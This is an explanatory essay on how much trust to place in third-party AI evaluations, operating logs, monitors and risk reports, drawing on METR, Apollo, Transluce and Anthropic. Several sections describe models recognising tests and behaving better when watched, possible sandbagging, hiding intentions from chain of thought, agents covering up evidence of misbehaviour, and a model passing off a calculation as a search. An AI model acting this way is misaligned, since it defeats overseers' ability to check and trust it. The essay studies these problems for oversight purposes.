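A company can bias a result by its choice of evaluator even if every candidate is honest. Suppose ten groups could test the health chatbot, and five of them use methods that would miss its dosing errors. If someone picked a group at random, a dangerous chatbot would get a clean report half the time and an acceptable chatbot always would, so a clean report would halve the odds that the chatbot is dangerous. But if the company knows which five groups would miss the errors and picks one of them, the report will be clean whether or not the chatbot is dangerous, so it is no evidence.

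CNA notes that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, each member of the team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but a company with this power could also use it to keep out the most sceptical people. There is no sign that OpenAI did so, and Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms, thinks the four groups are good choices. The simplest protection would be for someone other than the company to assign the evaluator. Failing that, the company could publish whom it turned down and why.

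Payment biases an evaluator who hopes for another contract. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR asked for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. Transluce also takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and office space.

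An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the company, because it needs permission to test an unreleased model and the company can refuse access next time. The dependence is much weaker when developers publish their models for anyone to run. On its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels each of its model evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Its tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were partnerships, while its 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish their models this way, involved neither company.

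Donations can bias evaluators in the other direction. People who fund research on catastrophic AI risk might find alarming results more interesting than reassuring ones, and an organisation that exists to look for dangers has some reason to keep finding them. If evaluators publish their donors and methods, readers can take this bias into account.

Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that it wants to stay a separate company. Even so, a supplier that helps fix a training run is partly judging its own repairs when it reports on how the run went.

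### Setting the questions

An evaluator can answer a narrow question correctly and still mislead readers about the whole system. If a chatbot company asks a hospital to check dosing advice for adults, and the chatbot's errors all concern children, the hospital's report of no errors will be accurate but will mislead parents.

AI companies have a good deal of influence over the questions. In September, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. Within the training run that OpenAI selected, METR can set its own priorities. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be "less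 expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. (Mother Jones has an interest here too, which it discloses. Its parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations.)

Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Even an entirely favourable result from work that narrow would be little evidence for the other three claims.

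Apollo's main protection is its right to explain its limits. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and readers learned of the narrowing from Meinke's complaint months before any report.

Past collaboration also affects which questions an evaluator thinks to ask. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming. That experience gives Apollo a better idea of where to look, but might make it slower to suspect methods it has already examined. Accountants call this risk a self-review threat and usually deal with it by giving the job to someone else, which is difficult in a field with so few specialists.

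### Access is a separate matter

An outside evaluator with no stake in the result can still learn very little if their access is limited. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access and breaks access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

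At AL1, evaluators send the model prompts and read its replies (black-box access), with minimal information about how the company built or tested it. This may be enough for a minor update. At AL2, they get substantial information and can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. This makes measurements less noisy because evaluators don't have to estimate those probabilities from repeated samples. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full access (white-box), including the ability to retrain the model for a test. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 for large jumps in capability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

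Limited access mostly causes evaluators to miss dangers. A tester who can use only the commercial version may run into filters that hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may allow too few trials for a statistically sound result. Short testing periods have the same effect. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Limited access can also produce false alarms, because evaluators lack the time to repeat a test that gave a surprising result or the information to interpret it.

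An invented example shows how access and independence trade off. Suppose an outsider with no ties to the company and one week of black-box access catches 20 percent of dangerous systems. An evaluator working inside the company catches 90 percent, but the company suppresses a third of those findings, so only 60 percent reach the public. If neither evaluator ever raises a false alarm, a dangerous system gets a clean public report 80 percent of the time from the outsider and 40 percent of the time from the insider. A clean report therefore divides the odds that a system is dangerous by 1.25 if it comes from the outsider and by 2.5 if it comes from the insider. The outsider's clean report is better evidence only if the company suppresses more than about 78 percent of the insider's findings.

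In practice nobody knows the suppression rate, which is why the publication terms matter so much. But the example suggests that regulators shouldn't automatically prefer the evaluator with the fewest conflicts of interest.

An evaluator may also have access to a model but not to the people who work on it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need people. OpenAI's programme is weak on this point. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in an NPR story that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio,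 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for evaluations of this kind, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce has negotiated a useful safeguard. It can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

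Giving evaluators more access can also bias their results. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that an evaluator working from a company account could see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

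### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ/NPR, 2026) reports the competing accounts. Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she had once had access to for work.

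OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once and that the misconduct went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that the company also referred to another breach of trust the employees had not mentioned. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the employees have reason to present their own conduct well.

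The dispute affects future evaluations even if OpenAI's account is correct. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a careful employee may now decide that it is safest not to talk to METR at all. The three warned that their former colleagues were already more reluctant to speak. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would the private staff interviews that METR proposed in October.

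### Editing and blocking publication

If a company could secretly veto unfavourable reports, the published ones would be selective, as when a developer runs a test three times and shows only the best result. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations and now has no veto over METR's findings.

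Redaction is still contentious. Chiodo says that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to follow political and commercial pressures. The companies reply that some material could help attackers or competitors, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI may remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Readers can't check why a company redacted a paragraph, but if an evaluator such as METR is free to object, its silence is mild evidence that the redaction did no harm.

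Two of OpenAI's terms limit what readers can learn more than ordinary redaction does. Transluce will examine at least one model that is for internal use only, and it can't publish results about that model. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released, the ones outsiders can most easily test.

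Under the other term, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An attested statement is still the company's claim about itself, so it ranks near the bottom of Srivastava's scale even though it appears in an outside evaluator's report.

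### Where evaluators come from and where they go

An evaluator who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient. Former employees bring inside knowledge, but they may have to criticise their friends' work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the usual protections against these conflicts of interest. A cooling-off period delays a move between evaluator and company so that the prospect of a job has less influence.

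Working inside the company can have a similar effect without any job offer. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the team would help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems. An easier check is to have a colleague who stays outside the company review the draft.

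There are also very few evaluators to rotate. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match each role on the development team, and METR is now sending people to both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR's methods have a blind spot, its assessments of both companies will share it. Choosing several evaluators with different methods reduces the problem. OpenAI's four groups offer some variety, since Goodfire studies a model's internals while Transluce reviews the company's tests.

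### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Some critics think outside evaluations mainly help AI companies by lending credibility to products they would release anyway. The industry's own description gives this view some support. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that such assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims". It also said that they add independent methods and expertise.

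The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) tests the criticism against the public record. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

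The 86 percent figure is probably higher than the true rate of inaction. To count as a response, a company had to publish a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or that fixed it without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some firms also have security reasons to keep quiet about a repair. The analysis does support the narrower conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell whether an evaluation changed anything. (Casper is also an author of the study of access levels, so the two are not entirely separate voices.)

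An evaluator's finding still counts as evidence if the company ignores it, because the company's failure to respond doesn't make the test less accurate. The lack of response may also add to the concern. But if companies advertise the reassuring evaluations and ignore the worrying ones, the public sees a skewed selection of results, even though each evaluator reported honestly.

The evaluators' dependence on goodwill is harder to address. Anthropic and OpenAI invited them and can decline to invite them again. Publishing the terms of access helps, because anyone who has read them will know if a company later breaks them by withdrawing access. Altman's critics, for example, could quote his promise of "employee-like access". But embarrassment hasn't so far produced the access he promised. A legal duty to admit auditors would be a firmer basis for access.

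### Who else could pay

A government could run the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on one frontier developer's policy blueprint, notes that the blueprint assumes a new market of private assessors. It argues that a government-run system could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess. Government evaluators would not depend on fees from the labs, but they might still have a conflict of interest if the same government buys a lab's models or is counting on them to stay ahead of another country.

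A pooled fund is another possibility. Each developer would pay a levy based on its size, and a separate body would choose the evaluators and pay them at fixed rates, so no evaluator's income would depend on pleasing a particular company.

Pollution control provides good evidence for this idea. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed the assignment, payment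 and checking together, so it can't show how much the pooled payment achieved by itself.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for AI. A pollution auditor can measure the smoke from any factory, but SecureBio's biologists couldn't easily swap jobs with Goodfire's interpretability researchers. An AI developer would also decide which models, records and employees the evaluator saw, unless the body that ran the fund had the power to demand them, while a factory can't easily hide its chimney.

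## What can evidence from ordinary operation show?

An operating record shows how a system behaves with its actual users. The health chatbot's spring log holds 200,000 conversations, including some with people who misspell their medicines or ask about five drugs at once. An evaluator could not think of all these questions in advance. The log also covers the whole product, including the safety filter, the app and the company's recent changes, while laboratory tests often examine the model alone.

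The size of a usage log matters most for detecting rare harms. A popular chatbot can have more conversations in a day than the 100,000 test prompts that Kaur treats as the practical limit. The log also predates any dispute, like the routine records that Judge Frank trusted in *Hoffman v. Palmer*.

But the log covers only the situations that came up. If no parent asked about combining two children's medicines that spring, 200,000 clean conversations give almost no information about how the chatbot would have answered, whereas a tester could find out by asking it.

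### Models that recognise a test

Operating records become more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company with a bland name or a convenient opportunity to misbehave. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from evaluations and ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a good deal since then.

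Recognising a test distorts the results only if the model then behaves differently, and Anthropic has found some evidence that this happens. In 2025 its researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of a test, and in some scenarios the model misbehaved more often. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, where evaluators could see it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised this possibility for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, and concluded that Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule this out.

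Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1 percent of real conversations, but recognises 90 percent of test prompts and always behaves well on those. Its harm rate on the test falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance that a 520-prompt test misses the problem rises from 0.5 percent to 59 percent. In the company's log of 200,000 real conversations, about 2,000 contain a harmful answer. A doctor who read 500 randomly chosen conversations from the log would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

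Evidence from real use can still be misleading. A model might mistake real users for testers and behave well only while it believes they are testing it. A model with bad intentions might also wait for an opportunity that everyday conversations never offer. METR made a similar point in its 2025 review when it disputed Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little by pretending to be less capable than it is. METR thought such a model could be misleading researchers while it waited for a better chance to do harm.

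In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to test a model on real requests before its release. They took past conversations with users, removed the final answer and had a newer model write a replacement. Because the requests came from real people, the model had fewer clues that it was being tested. The researchers found a kind of misbehaviour they had not been looking for, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and presented the result as if it had done a search. The method is harder to apply to agents that edit files or send messages, because evaluators have to simulate the files and the replies.

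### What a silent detector is worth

Companies have too many conversations for people to read, so they rely on automatic detectors. An absence of alerts is stronger evidence that harm is rare when the detector has higher sensitivity, meaning it flags a larger share of harmful conversations.

Suppose the health chatbot's monitor raises no alerts in a million conversations. If it catches every harmful answer, the zero-failure bound puts the harm rate below about 3 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. If it catches one harmful answer in five, there could be five times as much harm behind the same silence, so the bound rises to about 15 in a million. In symbols:

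h < 3 / (n × s)

Here h is the harm rate, n is the number of conversations and s is the sensitivity. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded, for a 95 percent confidence level. The table applies the formula to a million conversations, and its last column gives the chance that the company would see no alerts if the true harm rate were 10 in a million.

| Harmful conversations the detector catches | Upper bound on the harm rate | Chance of no alerts at a true rate of 10 in a million |
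|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in a million | 0.005% |
| Half | 6 in a million | 0.7% |
| One in five | 15 in a million | 14% |
| One in a hundred | 300 in a million | 90% |

Sensitivity is hard to measure because the company would need to know which harmful conversations its detector missed. The usual solution is to plant harmful conversations in the log. If staff plant 50 and the detector flags 10, the best estimate of sensitivity is 20 percent, but it could plausibly be between 10 and 34 percent. The bound in the example could then be between about 9 and 30 in a million. The planted conversations also have to resemble real ones. If staff spell everything correctly, they will overestimate how well the detector catches misspelled brand names.

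In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had found by other means. METR considered using its own collection of transcripts of misbehaviour, but METR and Anthropic's researchers agreed that these did not match the behaviours the monitors were meant to detect.

A detector may also not be running. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity blog post about that report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters that spot dangerous content) that it had not noticed earlier. The disclosure made its past assessment of some chemical and biological risks look too favourable. If a detector runs for only one month in twelve, a million conversations with no alerts count as about 83,000, and the bound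 rises from 3 to 36 in a million even if the detector is perfect while it runs.

The formula also treats conversations as independent trials, which they are not. People return with the same questions, and one faulty software update can affect thousands of answers at once. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 people who each had 20, and that conversations by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Under the correction that survey statisticians use, they are equivalent to about 345,000 independent conversations. With a detector that catches one case in five, the bound becomes about 43 in a million, nearly three times the figure in the table.

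Interpreting alerts, like interpreting their absence, requires knowing what share of dangerous answers the detector catches. The health chatbot's monitor raised 40 alerts in 200,000 conversations. If doctors read all 40 and judged that 30 were dangerous advice and 10 were false alarms, the company might report a rate of 1 dangerous answer in 6,667 conversations. But if the detector catches one case in five, about 150 dangerous answers reached users, or 1 in 1,333 conversations.

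### What the operator doesn't record

The company that runs a system decides which events to log, how long to keep the logs and which events count as incidents. It can have good reasons to record less, since users want privacy and some business customers insist that the provider keep nothing. But a company that never logs its agents' actions can truthfully report that it has no record of misconduct. In 2025, METR told Anthropic that the company's statements about "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing if Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and shared them with reviewers.

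Much of the harm also happens outside the logged conversation. A chatbot's log ends when the user closes the app, so it won't record an overdose that follows. A fraud victim may never have used the AI system that wrote the email. The fraudster's own log may look like an ordinary request for help with business correspondence, in which case even a very good detector couldn't find the harm from the text alone.

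An AI agent working on the company's own computers may be able to alter the record of its activity. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. Later that month it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

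An honestly kept log is still useful because an operator can search it again with a better detector, as Anthropic did with its past test runs, whereas nobody can later ask a forgotten user what happened. An outsider who wants to rely on a log that shows no incidents should ask for the detector's measured sensitivity, the dates on which it was running and the rules for what it recorded. The bound is simple to calculate from this information, but a count of zero alone could mean either that incidents were rare or that they went unrecorded.

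### Waymo's 270 million miles

Driverless cars have a much more informative operating record than chatbots. In November 2026 Fortune reported on an analysis by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis has a denominator (miles driven) and a comparison group. A count of injury crashes is also much more complete than a count of bad advice, because crashes are easier to notice.

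But Waymo did the analysis and has an obvious interest in the result. Outsiders can check the crash counts more easily than the mileage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems and publishes the reports, so anyone can compare them with Waymo's list. Waymo also publishes its crash data and describes its methods. The mileage figures come mostly from Waymo, although California's regulators collect some of them. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10 percent, its crash rate would look about 9 percent lower than it was, which is a small error compared with a difference of 82 percent.

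The main dispute is over the crash rate for human drivers. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, while people often don't report theirs to the police. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human rate, using a federal estimate that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Sceptics can dispute this adjustment, but assuming the 82 percent figure includes all of it, removing it would still leave Waymo with about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The dispute therefore affects the size of Waymo's advantage but can't plausibly eliminate it.

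Deciding which human drivers are comparable is harder. The average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in old cars with worn brakes. Beating that average supports the claim that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars reduces injuries, but not that the cars drive better than a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but critics can still reasonably ask for a tougher comparison.

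Deaths are too rare for the driving record to show much about how often driverless cars cause them. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than American drivers did (about 1.09 per 100 million miles). Waymo has driven roughly that distance, but in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If the calculation counts that death, regardless of fault, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, has long warned against claims about deaths that are based on too few miles.

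A crash count also misses dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. The evidence came from cameras on the buses, which Waymo does not control. No child was hurt, so these events would not have changed the injury figures. Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem.

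Insurance claims are another partly independent source. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Waymo co-wrote the study, so it lacks independence of interest. But the people who filed the claims decided for themselves that they had suffered a loss, and they would make different mistakes from the engineers who classify crashes. The agreement between the two kinds of data is therefore more informative than a second analysis of Waymo's own crash list would be.

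### Reports from users

People who use a system can report problems that its operator failed to record or would rather not disclose. In 2025 Jessica Dai and colleagues proposed evaluating an AI system by combining reports over time from anyone who has had a worrying experience with it, a method they call aggregated individual reporting. Individuals can describe problems that no evaluator thought of, and combining their reports shows whether a complaint is isolated or part of a pattern. If an outside body collects the reports, the operator can't decide which ones to keep.

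A count of reports doesn't show how often a system fails. Forty complaints about the health chatbot could come from forty bad answers or from four thousand, depending on how many people bother to complain. Some users won't realise the advice was wrong, and some of the worst affected may be too ill to write. A rival or an angry online community could also fabricate all forty.

Comparing groups of users partly avoids this difficulty. In a second paper from 2025, Dai and colleagues worked out when reports can show that one group suffers more harm than others, even if the number of unreported cases is unknown. Suppose parents of small children make up 5 percent of the chatbot's users but 40 percent of the people who complain. Parents then complain about 13 times as often per person as everyone else. Unless they are 13 times as willing to complain about the same problem, the chatbot probably gives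 them worse answers. The researchers turned this comparison into a statistical test that an analyst can update as each report arrives. On data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the test identified groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm, using only a fraction of the data that led to the original discoveries.

The comparison still needs a figure for how many parents use the chatbot, which usually only the company has.

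### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review can combine logs, tests and interviews into one judgement. Its date doesn't depend on an incident or a lawsuit, so the company has less freedom to choose a flattering moment. The fullest public series of these reviews covers Anthropic, which published a pilot report on its models' risks in October 2025 and broader risk reports in February and August 2026. METR reviewed all three, and a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6.

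*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It described the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. METR's reviewers saw a good deal of information that the public did not, both in this review and in later ones.

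| METR's review | Nonpublic evidence |
|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample data from alignment tests, written answers to METR's questions, and conversations with staff |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public report, and other materials |
| May 2026, automated research | An internal review, some results of monitoring for faster AI research, and details of a staff survey |
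| October 2026, misalignment | Examples missing from the public report |
| November 2026, automated research | The private version of the August report, and other internal data |
| November 2026, 11-week study | Figures on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff |

METR agreed with the pilot's conclusion. Its most useful contribution was to ask whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the models to keep bad intentions out of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An outside reader would not have known to ask this. Developers and monitors often read the chain of thought to look for bad intentions, and a model penalised for writing them down may learn to leave them out without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details,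 Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The first answer may have been honest. Knowledge of a company's training is scattered among many of its people, and an outsider's request can prompt someone to check. But METR had few ways to check the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, but had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account did not differ substantially. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train the models.

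METR's first draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then addressed many of them, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor issues. Readers benefit when a review improves the report, but someone who compares only the final documents will underestimate how much Anthropic got wrong before the review. METR disclosed the earlier numbers, and by May 2026 it was publishing its original review alongside the updated one and recommending that readers consult the original.

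### Agreeing with the conclusion, rejecting the evidence

METR's May 2026 review covered the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research. The worry is that an AI system could take over so much research that dangerous new capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

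METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because few people had answered, the questions were not detailed enough, and the framing could have influenced the replies. METR had found in earlier research that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which matters more in a small survey. METR also objected that the argument concentrated on full automation, although AI could contribute to the same danger just by speeding up research a good deal.

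METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so in the months since its release.

A reviewer can reject a company's case and still accept its conclusion. Suppose the reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the risk is high, which is a 20 percent chance. The survey has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, so it lowers the chance only to about 18 percent, and the reviewer rejects the company's case. Outside tests and months of public use together have a ratio of 0.1, so they lower the chance to about 2 percent, and the reviewer accepts the company's conclusion. A newspaper could accurately report either that METR endorsed Anthropic's assessment or that METR found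 Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and readers would get opposite impressions.

The absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research is fairly strong evidence that it could not, because the model had many customers and such an ability would probably have attracted attention. The same argument would not work for a model that the company used only internally.

The October 2026 review, which covered misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), was less favorable to Anthropic. The company had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report. METR's best guess was also "low", but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not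 confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last admission weakens METR's agreement as evidence. If METR would probably have reached the same verdict about a more dangerous model, the verdict has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reason for the agreement also won't hold for long, because models keep getting more capable. The August report covered the period up to July, and METR published its review on 20 October. By then, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished or was finishing training three more unreleased models.

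Some of the examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the August report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers would not have known this without METR's review. In the 2025 pilot, METR had found the redactions reasonable, and the only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned computing power and differences between models.

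### The study of Anthropic's speed

On 5 November 2026 METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The first reviewed the section on automated research in the August risk report. KSL reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the difference. The second document was a study METR carried out inside the company from 12 August to 29 October.

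The study's central estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

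METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's own document on an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that the public could not use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed. Outsiders with excellent methods but only public data could therefore have all reached the same wrong answer.

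METR treated staff opinion with the same caution as in May. In informal polls on Slack, employees with access to the strongest internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The polls would have produced a much more dramatic headline than the factor of two if Anthropic or a critic had published them alone.

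Readers can't repeat most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, includes METR's warning that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR's view of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data, changed several times as it learned more. By contrast, the redaction statement in METR's earlier review of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, says that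 nothing the companies removed was important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious argument, but the public can't judge whether it justifies each deletion. As a compromise, a second group of evaluators could read the same evidence and publish whether they agree.

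McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement adds some support, since a safety-conscious company has reason to play down how fast its risks are growing. But Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and investors may like to hear that its research is getting faster. He said the work with METR had begun earlier in the year, well before the company's September promise to admit embedded evaluators.

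The finding could have consequences under Anthropic's own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. If Anthropic releases the models that METR saw, outsiders can check some of the evidence themselves by running the benchmarks and seeing whether the scores rise as steeply as METR estimated.

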